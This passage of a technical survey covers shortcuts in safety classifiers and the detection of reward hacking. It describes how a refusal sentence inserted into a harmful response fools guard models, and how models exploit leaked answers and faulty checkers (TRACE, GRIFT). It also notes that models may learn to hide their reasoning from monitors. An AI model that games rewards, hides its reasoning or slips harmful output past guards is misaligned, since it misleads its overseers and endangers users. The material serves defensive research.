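Other requests are harmful only as a combination of sentences: "My neighbour is away until Sunday. How do I open a back door without a key?" Either sentence could come from someone with ordinary intentions, but together they suggest a burglary, so a classifier should need both to return the verdict "harmful". A classifier that flags the second sentence alone will block people who have locked themselves out. One that classifies windows of text separately can miss the harmful request if the two sentences are far apart in a long conversation. *HaloGuard 1.0* claims that its windows catch requests an attacker has spread across a text, but this should work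 only if at least one window contains enough of the pieces.

### Identity terms

Research on trigger words in this field began with toxicity classifiers. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) studied a model trained on Wikipedia talk page comments. The model gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in about 3% of the toxic training comments but only 0.5% of all comments. The researchers measured the bias by inserting different identity terms into the same sentence templates, and reduced it by adding non-toxic text containing those terms to the training data.

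Balkir, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, gave each word two scores. For necessity, they replaced the word with text from a language model and measured how much the prediction changed. For sufficiency, they kept the word and replaced other parts of the text. They tested several hate-speech detectors and found that the two scores for identity terms corresponded to different kinds of false alarm. If "women" is sufficient for the label, the detector will flag neutral sentences about women. If the word isn't necessary when the detector flags an attack on women, the detector may be responding to abuse in general, in which case it will also flag insults that don't target a protected group.

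### A refusal beside harmful content

Identity terms cause false alarms, but other cues can make classifiers miss harmful material. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026, not the team that developed input reduction) found that refusal wording is one such cue for guard models that classify responses. When they inserted a sentence declining the request into an otherwise unchanged harmful response, the guards often changed their verdict from harmful to harmless.

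The training data are a likely cause. Developers often collect harmless responses from models with safety training, which tend to refuse harmful prompts, and harmful responses from models without it. In WildGuardMix, a dataset for training guards, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled "harmless". In another dataset, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals (0.58%) are labeled "harmful". A guard can fit such data by treating any refusal as proof that the response is harmless, even though a response can refuse in one sentence and comply in the next.

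Feng and colleagues tested nine guards with three refusal sentences. They counted how many of the truly harmful responses a guard had flagged at first and then passed after the insertion of at least one of the sentences. As a control, they inserted three sentences that refuse nothing, such as a statement that Paris is the capital of France. These are the results on WildGuardMix's test set, with the sentence at the start of the response:

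| Guard | Training data | Changed to harmless by a refusal (%) | Changed to harmless by a control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7 | 5.0 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Undisclosed | 18.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Undisclosed | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Undisclosed | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Undisclosed | 6.0 | 3.9 |
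| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

The percentages include harmful responses that the guard had missed from the start. WildGuard originally caught only 67% of the harmful responses, so the refusal sentences undid more than half of its correct detections.

The two guards at the bottom of the table reacted to refusals hardly more than to the controls. The Aegis2 data includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses, many of which explain the harm or offer an alternative instead of simply refusing. This fits the training-data explanation, but the guards also differ in their base models and training methods, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

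WildGuard seems to respond more to the meaning of a refusal than to particular words. A full apology and refusal changed 37.7% of its verdicts, an apology alone changed 7.1%, and the same wording about the request, without the refusal, changed none. On the Aegis2 test set, a refusal at the start of the response changed 8% of Llama Guard 3 1B's verdicts, while one at the end changed 39%.

### Suppressing the shortcut inside the guard

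To weaken the shortcut without retraining the guards, Feng and colleagues adapted a method that gives an on/off switch to each attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens) and each neuron in the feed-forward layers. The method keeps the guard's weights fixed and optimises the switches so that the components left on reproduce the guard's correct verdicts and those switched off reproduce its mistaken ones. A penalty keeps the switched-off group small. The training examples were up to 300 harmful responses for which a refusal had changed the guard's verdict, plus 150 ordinary refusals and compliant responses. The researchers then permanently disabled the switched-off group, which made up 0.7% to 8.6% of the components, depending on the guard.

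They did this for seven guards and left out the two Nemotron models, which needed little repair. The average rate of changed verdicts fell from 16.39% to 3.44%, a relative reduction of 79%. The examples had refusals only at the start, but the rate also fell for refusals in the middle and at the end. On BeaverTails, a dataset not used in the optimisation, it fell from 17% to 4%. GuardReasoner 1B improved least on the main test, from 21.7% to 11.7%.

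Five of the guards also label whether a response is a refusal, which made it possible to check the repair for side effects. On unaltered responses, they recognised 98.9% of genuine refusals before the repair and 96.9% after it. Feng and colleagues conclude that the shortcut and the ability to recognise refusals depend on partly separate components. The guards' behaviour before the repair also supports this conclusion. When a refusal sentence changed the harmfulness verdict, it also changed the refusal label in 62% of cases for WildGuard but only 19% for Qwen3Guard 8B.

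Some of the improvement may come from flagging more responses overall. After the repair, Llama Guard 3 1B caught 77% of the harmful responses, up from 64%, but its F1 score, which combines this rate with precision, fell from 66.8 to 65.3. This implies that precision fell from about 70% to 56%. A guard can also change few verdicts because it misses most harmful responses. With only the neurons disabled, WildGuard never changed its verdict because of a refusal at the start of the response, but it caught only 30% of harmful responses, so there were few correct verdicts for a refusal to undo.

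### Finding the same cue by deletion

Reversing the insertion gives a reduced-input test. The tester takes a response that the guard labels "harmless", deletes the refusal sentence, and checks whether the verdict changes to "harmful". If it does, the original verdict depended on that sentence. It rarely should, because adding a refusal to an answer doesn't make the answer less harmful.

A tester who doesn't suspect refusals can delete each sentence in turn from the responses that the guard passes and read the sentences whose removal changes the verdict. Some will be legitimate context, such as a line identifying the text as a warning, so a person has to judge them. The test takes one extra call per sentence.

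WildGuardMix contains no refusal labeled harmful, so responses that combine a refusal with harm are probably rare in similar data. The tester can create them by splicing sentences from harmless responses into harmful ones, without having to guess the cue. The average effect of all the spliced sentences serves as the control.

Other reductions would miss the problem. Truncating the response after its first sentence may leave only the refusal, which really is harmless. Searching for a part sufficient for "harmless" fails because a blank response already gets that verdict. A backward search for the part sufficient for "harmful" would discard the refusal early, as it discarded "Python process" in the toy example. The cue would then appear in the order of deletions but not in the final subset.

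### Proposing patterns and checking them

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate both the search for suspicious patterns and the test of whether a classifier uses them. The main steps are:

1. GPT-4o receives batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each with a line of code that detects it.
2. Another model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code, and the pipeline merges duplicate patterns.
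3. A statistical test keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part.
4. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B checks the label.
5. The classifier scores both versions. A pattern counts as used if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, and the drop is statistically significant.

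Rewriting avoids the main objection to deletion, because the classifier receives fluent text with a known label. However, a rewrite can change more than the pattern being tested, and GPT-4o removes several patterns at once by default. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat the measured drop as an upper bound on the effect of any one pattern.

On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity, the method found ten patterns, and classifiers built on BERT and RoBERTa used all of them. Six of the patterns contained identity words. Removing religious words lowered BERT's toxicity probability by 43 percentage points in one training run, and removing words for sexual orientation lowered it by 49. A simpler method that listed the ten single words most strongly associated with toxicity found only insults and missed the identity words.

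The largest drop, 67 points, came from insults such as "idiot". Calling this a shortcut seems wrong, since insults are part of what makes a comment toxic. Ravuru and Srivastava similarly argue that sentiment words in reviews correlate with the label because they are what the task measures.

The patterns can also help repair a classifier. The researchers used them to balance the data for retraining BERT's final layer, and measured accuracy separately for toxic and non-toxic comments about each of eight identities. Accuracy in the worst of these 16 groups rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. An earlier study that used hand-labeled identities reached 70.1% in the worst group.

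Two models can also learn different patterns from the same dataset. On MultiNLI, the sentence-pair dataset, BERT used nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Ravuru and Srivastava emphasise that neither model used the pattern with the strongest association. This claim is less convincing, because the test had only 27 rewritten examples for that pattern. The average drop was 7.4 points, about as large as for some patterns that passed, so the test may have had too little data.

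### Apologies in safety preference data

Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first three steps on RewardBench2, a benchmark of preferences between responses. They measured each association with an odds ratio. If $p_1$ is the share of responses with a pattern that were preferred, and $p_0$ is the share without it that were preferred, then

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}.$$

A value of 1 means no association. For patterns that go with rejection, the shares count rejected responses instead. The safety part of the benchmark had 61 significant patterns, including these:

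| Pattern | Associated outcome | Odds ratio | Share with that outcome (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrase, where the prompt concerns personal information | Preferred | 161 | 100 |
| Apologetic words | Preferred | 25.5 | 89 |
| Apology or refusal at the start | Preferred | 15.6 | 78 |
| "Cannot", "can't" or "unable" | Preferred | 10.2 | 67 |
| Digits in the response | Rejected | 2.4 | 82 |

The figures for apologetic words imply that about 24% of the responses without them were preferred. The odds ratio of 161 deserves less weight, because the ratio should be infinite if every response with the pattern was preferred. The published number must therefore come from rounding or a statistical correction.

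These are correlations in a dataset, and the researchers didn't test whether any reward model uses them. The correlations may also be appropriate, since refusing is often the right response to a harmful prompt. A reward model would be using a shortcut if it still favoured the refusal after the prompt was swapped for a harmless one, or when the response went on to comply. Another test would be to delete the apology from a preferred response and compare it with the rejected one again, which would show whether the model's preference depends on the apology.

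### Same vocabulary, opposite labels

Developers can also break the correlation before training. If "malware" appears equally often in harmful and harmless prompts, the word alone does not predict the label. *HaloGuard 1.0* builds its training data on this principle, using a written safety policy with 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, a language model writes matching harmless prompts that keep the topic and as much of the alarming vocabulary as possible but change the intent. For example, the model might pair a request to misuse a chemical with a question about the law on that chemical. Both prompts in a pair go into the same part of the data, so the guard is never tested on the counterpart of a prompt it was trained on.

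Of the roughly 1.26 million prompts, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful topic, and 17% are everyday requests. The everyday requests address a different kind of false alarm, in which a guard flags ordinary text because of its format or tone.

Pairing harmful prompts with harmless counterparts can introduce a new cue for "harmless". The harmless counterparts all use one of nine legitimate frames, such as legal, historical or journalistic. If harmful prompts rarely use these frames, the guard could learn to treat any request that mentions history or the law as safe, and an attacker could add such a mention to any request. The developers try to prevent this by putting some harmful and harmless prompts in the same wrappers, including role play and research pretexts. A direct check would be to delete the legal or historical frame from harmful prompts that the guard labels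 harmless and count how many it then flags.

Changing only one class of examples can easily create a cue. In an early version of the data, the developers had translated only the harmful prompts into other languages, and the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with almost complete confidence. The developers fixed this by translating both harmful and harmless prompts into 46 languages. Translating whole sentences would have exposed this cue, but deleting words would not, because the remaining words would still have been in the same script.

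The smaller HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 score of 90.9 across seven benchmarks, compared with 87.0 for the best competing guard in the comparison, which has 7 billion parameters. The result is promising, but the guards differ in base model and in all their training data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the pairs. HaloGuard's data also drew on training prompts from WildGuard and ToxicChat as style examples, and its largest gains came on the benchmarks from those two sources. The false-positive rate of the larger 4-billion-parameter HaloGuard model is uncertain because the abstract gives 3.5% but a results table gives 4.7%.

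### Classifiers that mark the words behind a verdict

In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) train a guard called LEG to show which words support its verdict. A shared network feeds two small classifiers, one that classifies the whole prompt and one that classifies each word. The largest version has 304 million parameters.

Existing datasets don't label the words that make a prompt unsafe, so GPT-4o-mini created these labels. It answered two leading questions about every prompt, one asking why the prompt was safe and the other why it was unsafe. If GPT-4o-mini accepted the correct premise and rejected the false one, the words that appeared in both answers were kept. Otherwise, the prompt received no word labels. Training also gives extra weight to difficult words whose label in context matches their usual one. For example, "kill" gets this weight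 in a question about killing someone, but not in one about killing a computer process.

LEG's marked words matched the GPT-4o-mini labels much better than the words selected by SHAP, a standard explanation method. On the AEGIS2.0 dataset, the F1 scores were 79.6 and 45.9. In the terms that DeYoung and colleagues use, this mostly measures plausibility. To test faithfulness, Islam and Surdeanu masked the words that LEG had marked as unsafe with the most confidence and classified the prompts again. These are the F1 scores for the largest version, trained and tested on the same dataset:

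| Dataset | Full prompt | Top word masked | Top two masked | Top three masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 87.8 | 66.1 | 50.3 | 37.8 |
| WildGuardMix | 88.0 | 83.9 | 80.2 | 77.7 |
| ToxicChat | 79.8 | 70.9 | 63.2 | 56.8 |

They conclude that the explanations are faithful because masking the marked words consistently lowers performance. Masking random words for comparison would make the case stronger. The calculation also assumes that every masked prompt is still unsafe, but a classifier may be right to change its verdict if masking leaves "How do I [mask] someone?"

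The classifier may be relying on poor reasons even if the explanations are faithful. On AEGIS2.0, hiding three words removed more than half of the F1 score. One would expect this drop from a keyword detector, but also from a good classifier on short prompts where a few words make the prompt harmful. Telling these apart requires harmless prompts with the same words. The masking test also covers only words marked as unsafe, so it can't show what leads LEG to label a harmful prompt safe.

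### Masking tests for probes

Some developers detect harmful requests with a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input instead of the text. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined probes trained to separate malicious prompts from benign ones. The probes generalised poorly to new datasets, and simple classifiers based on short word sequences performed about as well. Experiments with controlled changes to the prompts indicated that the probes had learned trigger words and the typical form of instructions rather than whether a request was harmful.

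A keyword can affect a probe through more than one token. Suppose the probe averages the activations $h_1, \dots, h_n$ of the prompt's tokens and computes

$$\sigma\Big(w \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i + b\Big).$$

Leaving the keyword's own activation out of the average may not change a keyword detector's verdict, because the language model has already passed information about the word to later tokens. Masking the word in the text and rerunning the language model removes that information too, but it also changes how the model interprets the rest of the sentence. Like any other removal, this test therefore needs a control in which random words are masked instead.

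Researchers can also erase a feature directly from a model's activations. Ravuru and Srivastava tried this with LEACE, a method that removes the directions in which a model represents chosen features. It lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 92% to 72%, although rewriting the reviews without the same sentiment words had changed the predicted probabilities by less than one percentage point on average. They attribute the loss to LEACE erasing sentiment information in general. A probe that fails after a similar erasure may therefore have relied on the meaning of the request rather than its keywords.

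## Cutting reasoning short to expose flaws in a reward

The tests described so far shorten what a grader receives. Xu and colleagues, for example, deleted steps from solutions before a reward model scored them. Another kind of test shortens the reasoning of the model being graded. The tester stops the model partway through its written reasoning and makes it answer at once. If this early answer already earns full marks, the model may have found a way to earn the reward without doing the task. In that case, the fault lies in the reward or the training prompts. A checking program might accept wrong answers, or a prompt might give the answer away. Exploiting such flaws is called reward hacking.

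### Early answering

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used this technique, which they called early answering, for a different purpose: to test whether a model's written reasoning influences its answer. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight multiple-choice tests and collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question, averaging four sentences per sample. They cut each sample off before the first sentence and after every sentence, asking for an answer each time. They then measured how often the early answer matched the one given after the full reasoning.

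They summarised each test by the area over the resulting curve, which is 0 if the early answers always match the final one. These are four of the results:

| Test | Area over the curve | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 0.12 | 68 | 71 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96 | 96 |

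On ARC Easy, the model could answer nearly all the questions without reasoning, so reasoning changed few of its answers. On LogiQA, reasoning changed many answers but hardly improved accuracy. Early answering therefore measures how much the answer depends on the reasoning, not whether the reasoning is good. Lanham and colleagues also point out that an explanation written after the conclusion is settled can still be faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) raises the possibility that larger models already hold the knowledge the reasoning would supply, so an early answer that matches the final one could reflect ability.

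### How TRACE works

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, turned early answering into a test for reward hacking called TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation). TRACE scores single responses, whereas Lanham and colleagues had compared whole models and tests. It also checks whether the early answer earns the reward, instead of whether it matches the final answer. This matters when a flawed reward accepts many answers. If a checker accepts any negative number, a model might answer −3 early on and −22 at the end, and both would earn the reward even though they don't match.

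The procedure has six steps:

1. Let the model respond to a prompt, and keep its full reasoning.
2. Cut the reasoning at several percentages of its length. The prompt stays whole, including any answer it gives away.
3. After each cut, insert the markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer, so that the model has to answer immediately.
4. Estimate the expected reward at that point. For mathematics, this is the average reward of five sampled answers. For programming, it is the share of tests that one sampled program passes, or 1 if the program exploits a flaw in the reward.
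5. Plot the expected reward against the percentage of reasoning, and compute the area under the curve.
6. Flag the response if its area is larger than the average for the same model before training.

Let $g_t$ be the expected reward after $t$ percent of the reasoning. With cuts at every quarter, joining the points by straight lines gives an area of

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{g_0}{2} + g_{25} + g_{50} + g_{75} + \frac{g_{100}}{2}\right).$$

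Here are two invented responses to the same problem:

| Response | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a leaked answer | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Works the answer out | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.325 |

A model that solves the problem and one that copies the answer both earn full marks, so the final reward doesn't distinguish them. The length of the reasoning may not either, because the model that copies can still write a long derivation.

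The threshold in the last step removes the need for labeled examples of cheating. Wang and colleagues assume that the model doesn't cheat before training and that its average score reflects normal effort on the easiest problems. If the trained model needs even less reasoning on harder problems, they take this as a sign of cheating. Legitimate training could also raise the score, since a model that improves at math may need less reasoning to reach the answer. But in their experiments, the scores of models trained on a reward without a flaw stayed flat or fell.

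Two unrelated works from 2026 use the name TRACE. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduced the TRACE benchmark, which uses 517 records of coding sessions to test whether language models notice reward hacking. *TRACE* (2026) is a method for assessing the structure of a model's arguments.

### Leaked answers and faulty rewards

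Wang and colleagues planted four flaws and trained models to exploit them:

| Task | Flaw in the prompt | Flaw in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The correct answer stands before the problem, like a problem number | The checker accepts any negative number |
| Programming | The prompt includes a correct program and an instruction not to use it | The checker accepts any program that contains "else" |

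They also trained models on versions of the tasks without these flaws. To decide which responses counted as hacked when answers were leaked, they replaced the correct answer in the prompt with a wrong one. If the model then failed, they labeled its original response as hacked. For the faulty rewards, they scored the same response again with a sound checker.

Wang and colleagues compared TRACE with monitors, which are models prompted to judge whether a solution is genuine. The mathematics monitor had 72 billion parameters and the programming monitor had 32 billion, far more than most of the models they were checking. Wang and colleagues report that TRACE's F1 scores were over 65% higher than the monitor's in mathematics and over 30% higher in programming.

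The written reasoning often contained little evidence of cheating for the monitor to detect. One model worked out that $n = 22$ and then submitted −22, so the minus sign was the only evidence. In another response, to a chessboard puzzle, the model calculated a profit of 2 but gave the leaked answer, 0, as the maximum. Forcing a model to answer early can expose both kinds of cheating. Models that exploited the faulty checker also gave negative numbers when their reasoning was cut short early, and those that relied on a leak could often give the leaked answer before they had derived anything. Neither monitoring the reasoning nor cutting it short worked on one small model that had learned to skip the reasoning.

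Another experiment used responses from one model, Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to use leaked answers. TRACE's F1 score was close to 1.0 for mathematics and 0.6 for programming, while the monitor's was about 0.7 for mathematics and below 0.1 for programming. However, some of the honest responses were to prompts with no leaked answer, so TRACE could do well by detecting whether a leak was present. The earlier comparison is stronger evidence because the hacking and honest models both received prompts with the same flaws.

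TRACE also worked when only part of the training data was flawed. In one case, only the Olympiad problems, about a quarter of the data, had leaked answers, and TRACE's F1 score still rose above 0.8 once the model had learned to exploit them.

Wang and colleagues then tried to use the scores to find the planted flaw. They sorted the responses into two clusters by TRACE score and asked a language model how the clusters differed. It identified the answers disguised as problem numbers, but failed when the clusters were based on the monitor's labels instead. They describe this as discovering unknown loopholes, but their instructions to the model already said that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question. The experiment shows that TRACE scores separate the two kinds of prompt well enough for a model to recognise a flaw that has been described to it, which is easier than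 finding one that nobody suspects.

### When cheating and honest work look alike

TRACE assumes that cheating takes less reasoning than doing the task. A test with harder leaks gives this some support. Wang and colleagues replaced the leaked answer with a calculation, for example writing 12 as 3×3+3. The more steps the calculation took, the longer the model needed in training to learn to exploit it. But even with three steps, the model eventually earned nearly the full reward, so models can also learn cheats that require some work. Such cheats might not produce a high TRACE score. The monitor was more useful here because the model had to write the calculation down.

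Honest work can also take very little reasoning. In Lanham and colleagues' study, the model got 96% of the ARC Easy questions right both with and without reasoning. If each correct answer earned a reward of 1, the average score on such a test would be about 0.96, slightly higher than the score of the response above that copied a leaked answer. The threshold doesn't solve this problem if the model faces easy questions after training on hard ones.

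Multiple-choice questions have a similar effect, since a model that guesses among four options earns a quarter of the reward on average without reasoning. Wang and colleagues observed that models trained on such questions relied less on their reasoning, probably because they guessed from the options.

Overthinking raises the score as well. Suppose the honest response in the example reaches its answer and then spends just as long checking it. The original curve now covers only the first half of the reasoning, and the expected reward is 1 throughout the second half. The area becomes

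$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.325) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1) \approx 0.66,$$

about twice its original value, although the model worked just as hard to find the answer. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring how much training has raised the scores on problems known to have no flaw, and correcting the threshold accordingly. They haven't tested this.

The threshold also fails if the model already cheats before training. If half of its responses look like the copied one in the example and half like the honest one, the average is about 0.64 instead of 0.325, and the tester can no longer detect moderate cheating. A clean set of problems would provide a better threshold, but the tester has to know they are clean.

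A model doesn't need special training to use an obviously leaked answer. In *Self-Commitment Latency*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an ordinary 3-billion-parameter Qwen model 50 arithmetic problems from GSM8K, each with and without a hint that stated the answer. Every 30 tokens, they cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately, five times. They recorded the first point at which at least four of the five answers matched the model's final answer. The median was 73% of the way through the reasoning without the hint and 3% with it.

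This method returns to Lanham and colleagues' original criterion, so it needs no reward or correct answer. The model committed to an answer later without the hint than with it on 43 of the 50 problems. Across all responses, the area under the ROC curve was 0.878, where 0.5 is chance. This is the probability that the model commits later in a randomly chosen response without a hint than in a randomly chosen one with a hint. On the 40 problems the model solved both times, the area was 0.931, so the method isn't merely detecting mistakes.

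The result shows that the model settles on an answer early when the prompt contains it, but nothing in the experiment made using the hint improper. The model also committed early on easy problems without a hint. Dropping the reward can also hide an exploit, because a model that exploits the checker for negative numbers may keep changing its number and seem undecided, although every answer earns the reward. The method also takes a lot of computation. A 900-token solution needs about 30 cuts and 150 forced answers, and Shen and colleagues recommend the method for audits instead of continuous monitoring.

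As with other removals, a wrong early answer may result from the interruption itself as well as from the missing steps. For complicated tasks, Wang and colleagues suggest asking the model to wrap up its reasoning before it answers, and measuring how quickly it can wrap up.

### GRIFT and gradient fingerprints

A later method avoids cutting the reasoning. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, who include the first author of the TRACE paper, start from the idea that a model processes a response differently when it exploits a flaw. Their method, GRIFT, looks for this difference in the model's gradients. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ made up of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the starting point is the usual training loss,

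$$\mathcal{L}(y \mid x) = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The gradient of this loss shows how the model's parameters would have to change to make the response more likely. GRIFT uses it as follows:

1. Choose the five layers that change the model's internal representations most, and add a small set of trainable parameters to each.
2. Compute the gradient for those parameters, compress it to 1,024 numbers by a random projection, and scale the result to length 1. This is the response's fingerprint.
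3. Sort the fingerprints of many responses into two clusters.
4. Inspect the 16 responses closest to the centre of each cluster, and decide which cluster contains the hacking.
5. Score every response by its distances to the two centres.

If $d_h$ and $d_n$ are the squared distances to the hacking and non-hacking centres, the score for hacking is

$$\frac{e^{-d_h}}{e^{-d_h} + e^{-d_n}}.$$

The researchers reused the leaked answers in mathematics and programming and added AR-LSAT, multiple-choice logic questions on which a model can earn the reward by guessing. They report that GRIFT improved detection by over 25% relative to baselines that included TRACE and a monitor. On AR-LSAT, the F1 scores were around 80% for GRIFT, 60% for TRACE and 40% for the monitor. For programming, they were around 80%, 60% and 10%. Early in the mathematics training, GRIFT reached 77%, while TRACE reached at most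 53%.

GRIFT had help that the other methods lacked, since it requires someone to inspect 32 responses. In the experiments, GPT-5.3 did this in place of a human expert. GRIFT also requires access to the model's weights. The AR-LSAT labels differ from the other labels in what they measure, because GPT-5 labeled a response as hacked if the answer was right but the reasoning was unsound, which could also describe an honest mistake followed by luck.

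GRIFT's advantage also disappears once hacking is widespread. In mathematics, its F1 score fell from 0.67 at step 15 of training to 0.16 at step 20, when 92% of the responses were hacked. Wang, Pham and colleagues attribute this drop to the clustering method, which tends to form groups of similar size. They consider early detection more useful anyway, because developers can still intervene. F1 is also hard to interpret when the classes are so uneven. At 92%, a detector that flagged every response as hacked would score 0.96 if F1 were calculated for hacked responses, and 0 if it were calculated for honest ones.

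### Sufficiency as a training signal

Developers who can measure how early a response becomes sufficient for the reward may want to use that measure in training. The mildest way is to filter the training data. Wang, Pham and colleagues stopped training before hacking became dominant and sampled new responses from the model. They kept those with correct final answers, used TRACE or GRIFT to remove suspected hacks, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. For mathematics and programming, "true accuracy" below counts only responses that the swap test confirmed as genuine. For AR-LSAT, the figures are ordinary test accuracy.

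| Model | Mathematics, true accuracy (%) | Programming, true accuracy (%) | AR-LSAT, test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where training stopped | 30.5 | 19.6 | 45.6 |
| Ordinary training continued | 5.7 | 16.2 | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuned on a random selection | 32.0 | 15.9 | 48.3 |
| Fine-tuned on TRACE's selection | 35.0 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuned on GRIFT's selection | 37.1 | 23.3 | 53.5 |
| Trained without the flaw | 48.4 | 36.5 | – |

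TRACE's selection helped in mathematics and on AR-LSAT but was no better than random selection in programming. It also raised the model's accuracy on programming prompts with leaked solutions from 49.5% to 67.2%, so the model apparently came to rely more on the leaks. GRIFT's lead over TRACE is about nine problems out of 440 in mathematics and about seven out of 230 on AR-LSAT, so the difference in programming is more convincing.

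A stronger measure would be to penalise high TRACE scores during training. Wang and colleagues haven't tried this, but they expect it to backfire because, in earlier work, models learned to disguise their reasoning when a monitor's verdict was part of the reward. A model that copies leaked answers could avoid the penalty by answering wrongly whenever its reasoning is cut short and using the leak only after reasoning in full. It would still cheat, but the test would no longer detect it. A penalty would also discourage honest solutions that reach the answer quickly.

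*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tests a different use of sufficiency, in which the reward favours it. Here sufficiency applies to the set of features a model cites in an explanation, so the results don't bear directly on truncated reasoning. The model explains why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request, based on features such as the user's role and the target domain. The researchers could compute every minimal sufficient reason, meaning a smallest set of features that fixes the decision whatever values the others take. They could therefore measure the true quality of each explanation while training the model on a flawed substitute for that measure.

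One substitute reward checked only whether the features an explanation cited were sufficient for the decision. Suppose a policy blocks a request because it contains a secret and goes to an outside domain, and these two features are the only minimal sufficient reason. An explanation that cites both, along with six irrelevant features, is still sufficient, so it gets full marks. Its recall is 1 but its precision is only 2/8, so the true reward, which is based on the F1 score, is 0.4. Carter and colleagues' definition of a sufficient input subset excludes such padding because it also requires the subset to be minimal.

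The 4-billion-parameter model learned to pad its explanations with extra features. The number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in a second. In the first run, the sufficiency reward reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Models trained on the true reward instead raised it to 0.838 and 0.905. Checking the sufficiency reward before training would have given some warning, since it scored the worse of two explanations higher in 21% of comparisons.

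The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. In ten further runs with different software, models and settings, the sufficiency reward always led to worse explanations than the true reward, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. But the loss was only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 originally, and none of the possible causes the researchers tested accounted for the gap. Rewarding recall alone also led to padding, and the researchers recommend adding a precision term to both kinds of reward.

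## Open-ended outputs for which no part of the input suffices

Cutting reasoning short works as a test in mathematics and programming because a program can score an early answer. Many of the texts that graders assess have no answer that a program can score. An essay or a medical note is good or bad as a whole, and a judge's own output may be a paragraph of criticism. This creates three difficulties for reduced-input tests.

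### Three difficulties

A free-text output has no single label to compare between the full and reduced inputs. Suppose a judge writes "the argument is thin" about a full essay and "more evidence would help" about a shortened one. The tester needs a rule for deciding whether these count as the same output. Exact matching would count almost every rewording as a change. Automatic similarity measures allow rewording but can miss subtle differences in meaning. Asking another language model whether the two texts agree adds a second judge that may also rely on shortcuts.

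Many outputs can also be acceptable, so a changed output isn't necessarily a fault. If deleting a paragraph of an article changes a model's summary, the paragraph may have mattered, or the model may have produced another good summary. When Kumar and colleagues added a reference summary to the article, they found that this variety can mislead judges too. A tester can partly control for variety by running the model several times on the unchanged input and measuring how much its output varies.

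Finally, qualities such as completeness, coherence and originality depend on the whole text. Suppose a note $x$ has to record $n$ facts, and let $p_i(x)$ be 1 if it records fact $i$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{complete}(x) = \min_i p_i(x).$$

For a correct judge, part of a note is sufficient for the verdict "complete" only if it still records every fact. That part may be nearly the whole note, and a search for a smaller one finds nothing. This doesn't show that the judge is sound, because a judge that only counts words would also need most of the text. For the verdict "incomplete", the search returns no subset because even a blank page gets that verdict, which makes it the default decision.

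### An essay with its last third missing

Even when no small part of the input is sufficient, cutting some of it can be informative if the tester knows how the score should change. Suppose an essay grader marks a 900-word essay out of 10. The first 600 words contain the argument, and the last 300 contain replies to objections and the conclusion. The tester cuts the last 300 words and presents the rest as the complete essay.

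| Criterion | Maximum | Full essay | Expected after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Argument and evidence | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reply to objections | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Conclusion | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 9 | 6 |

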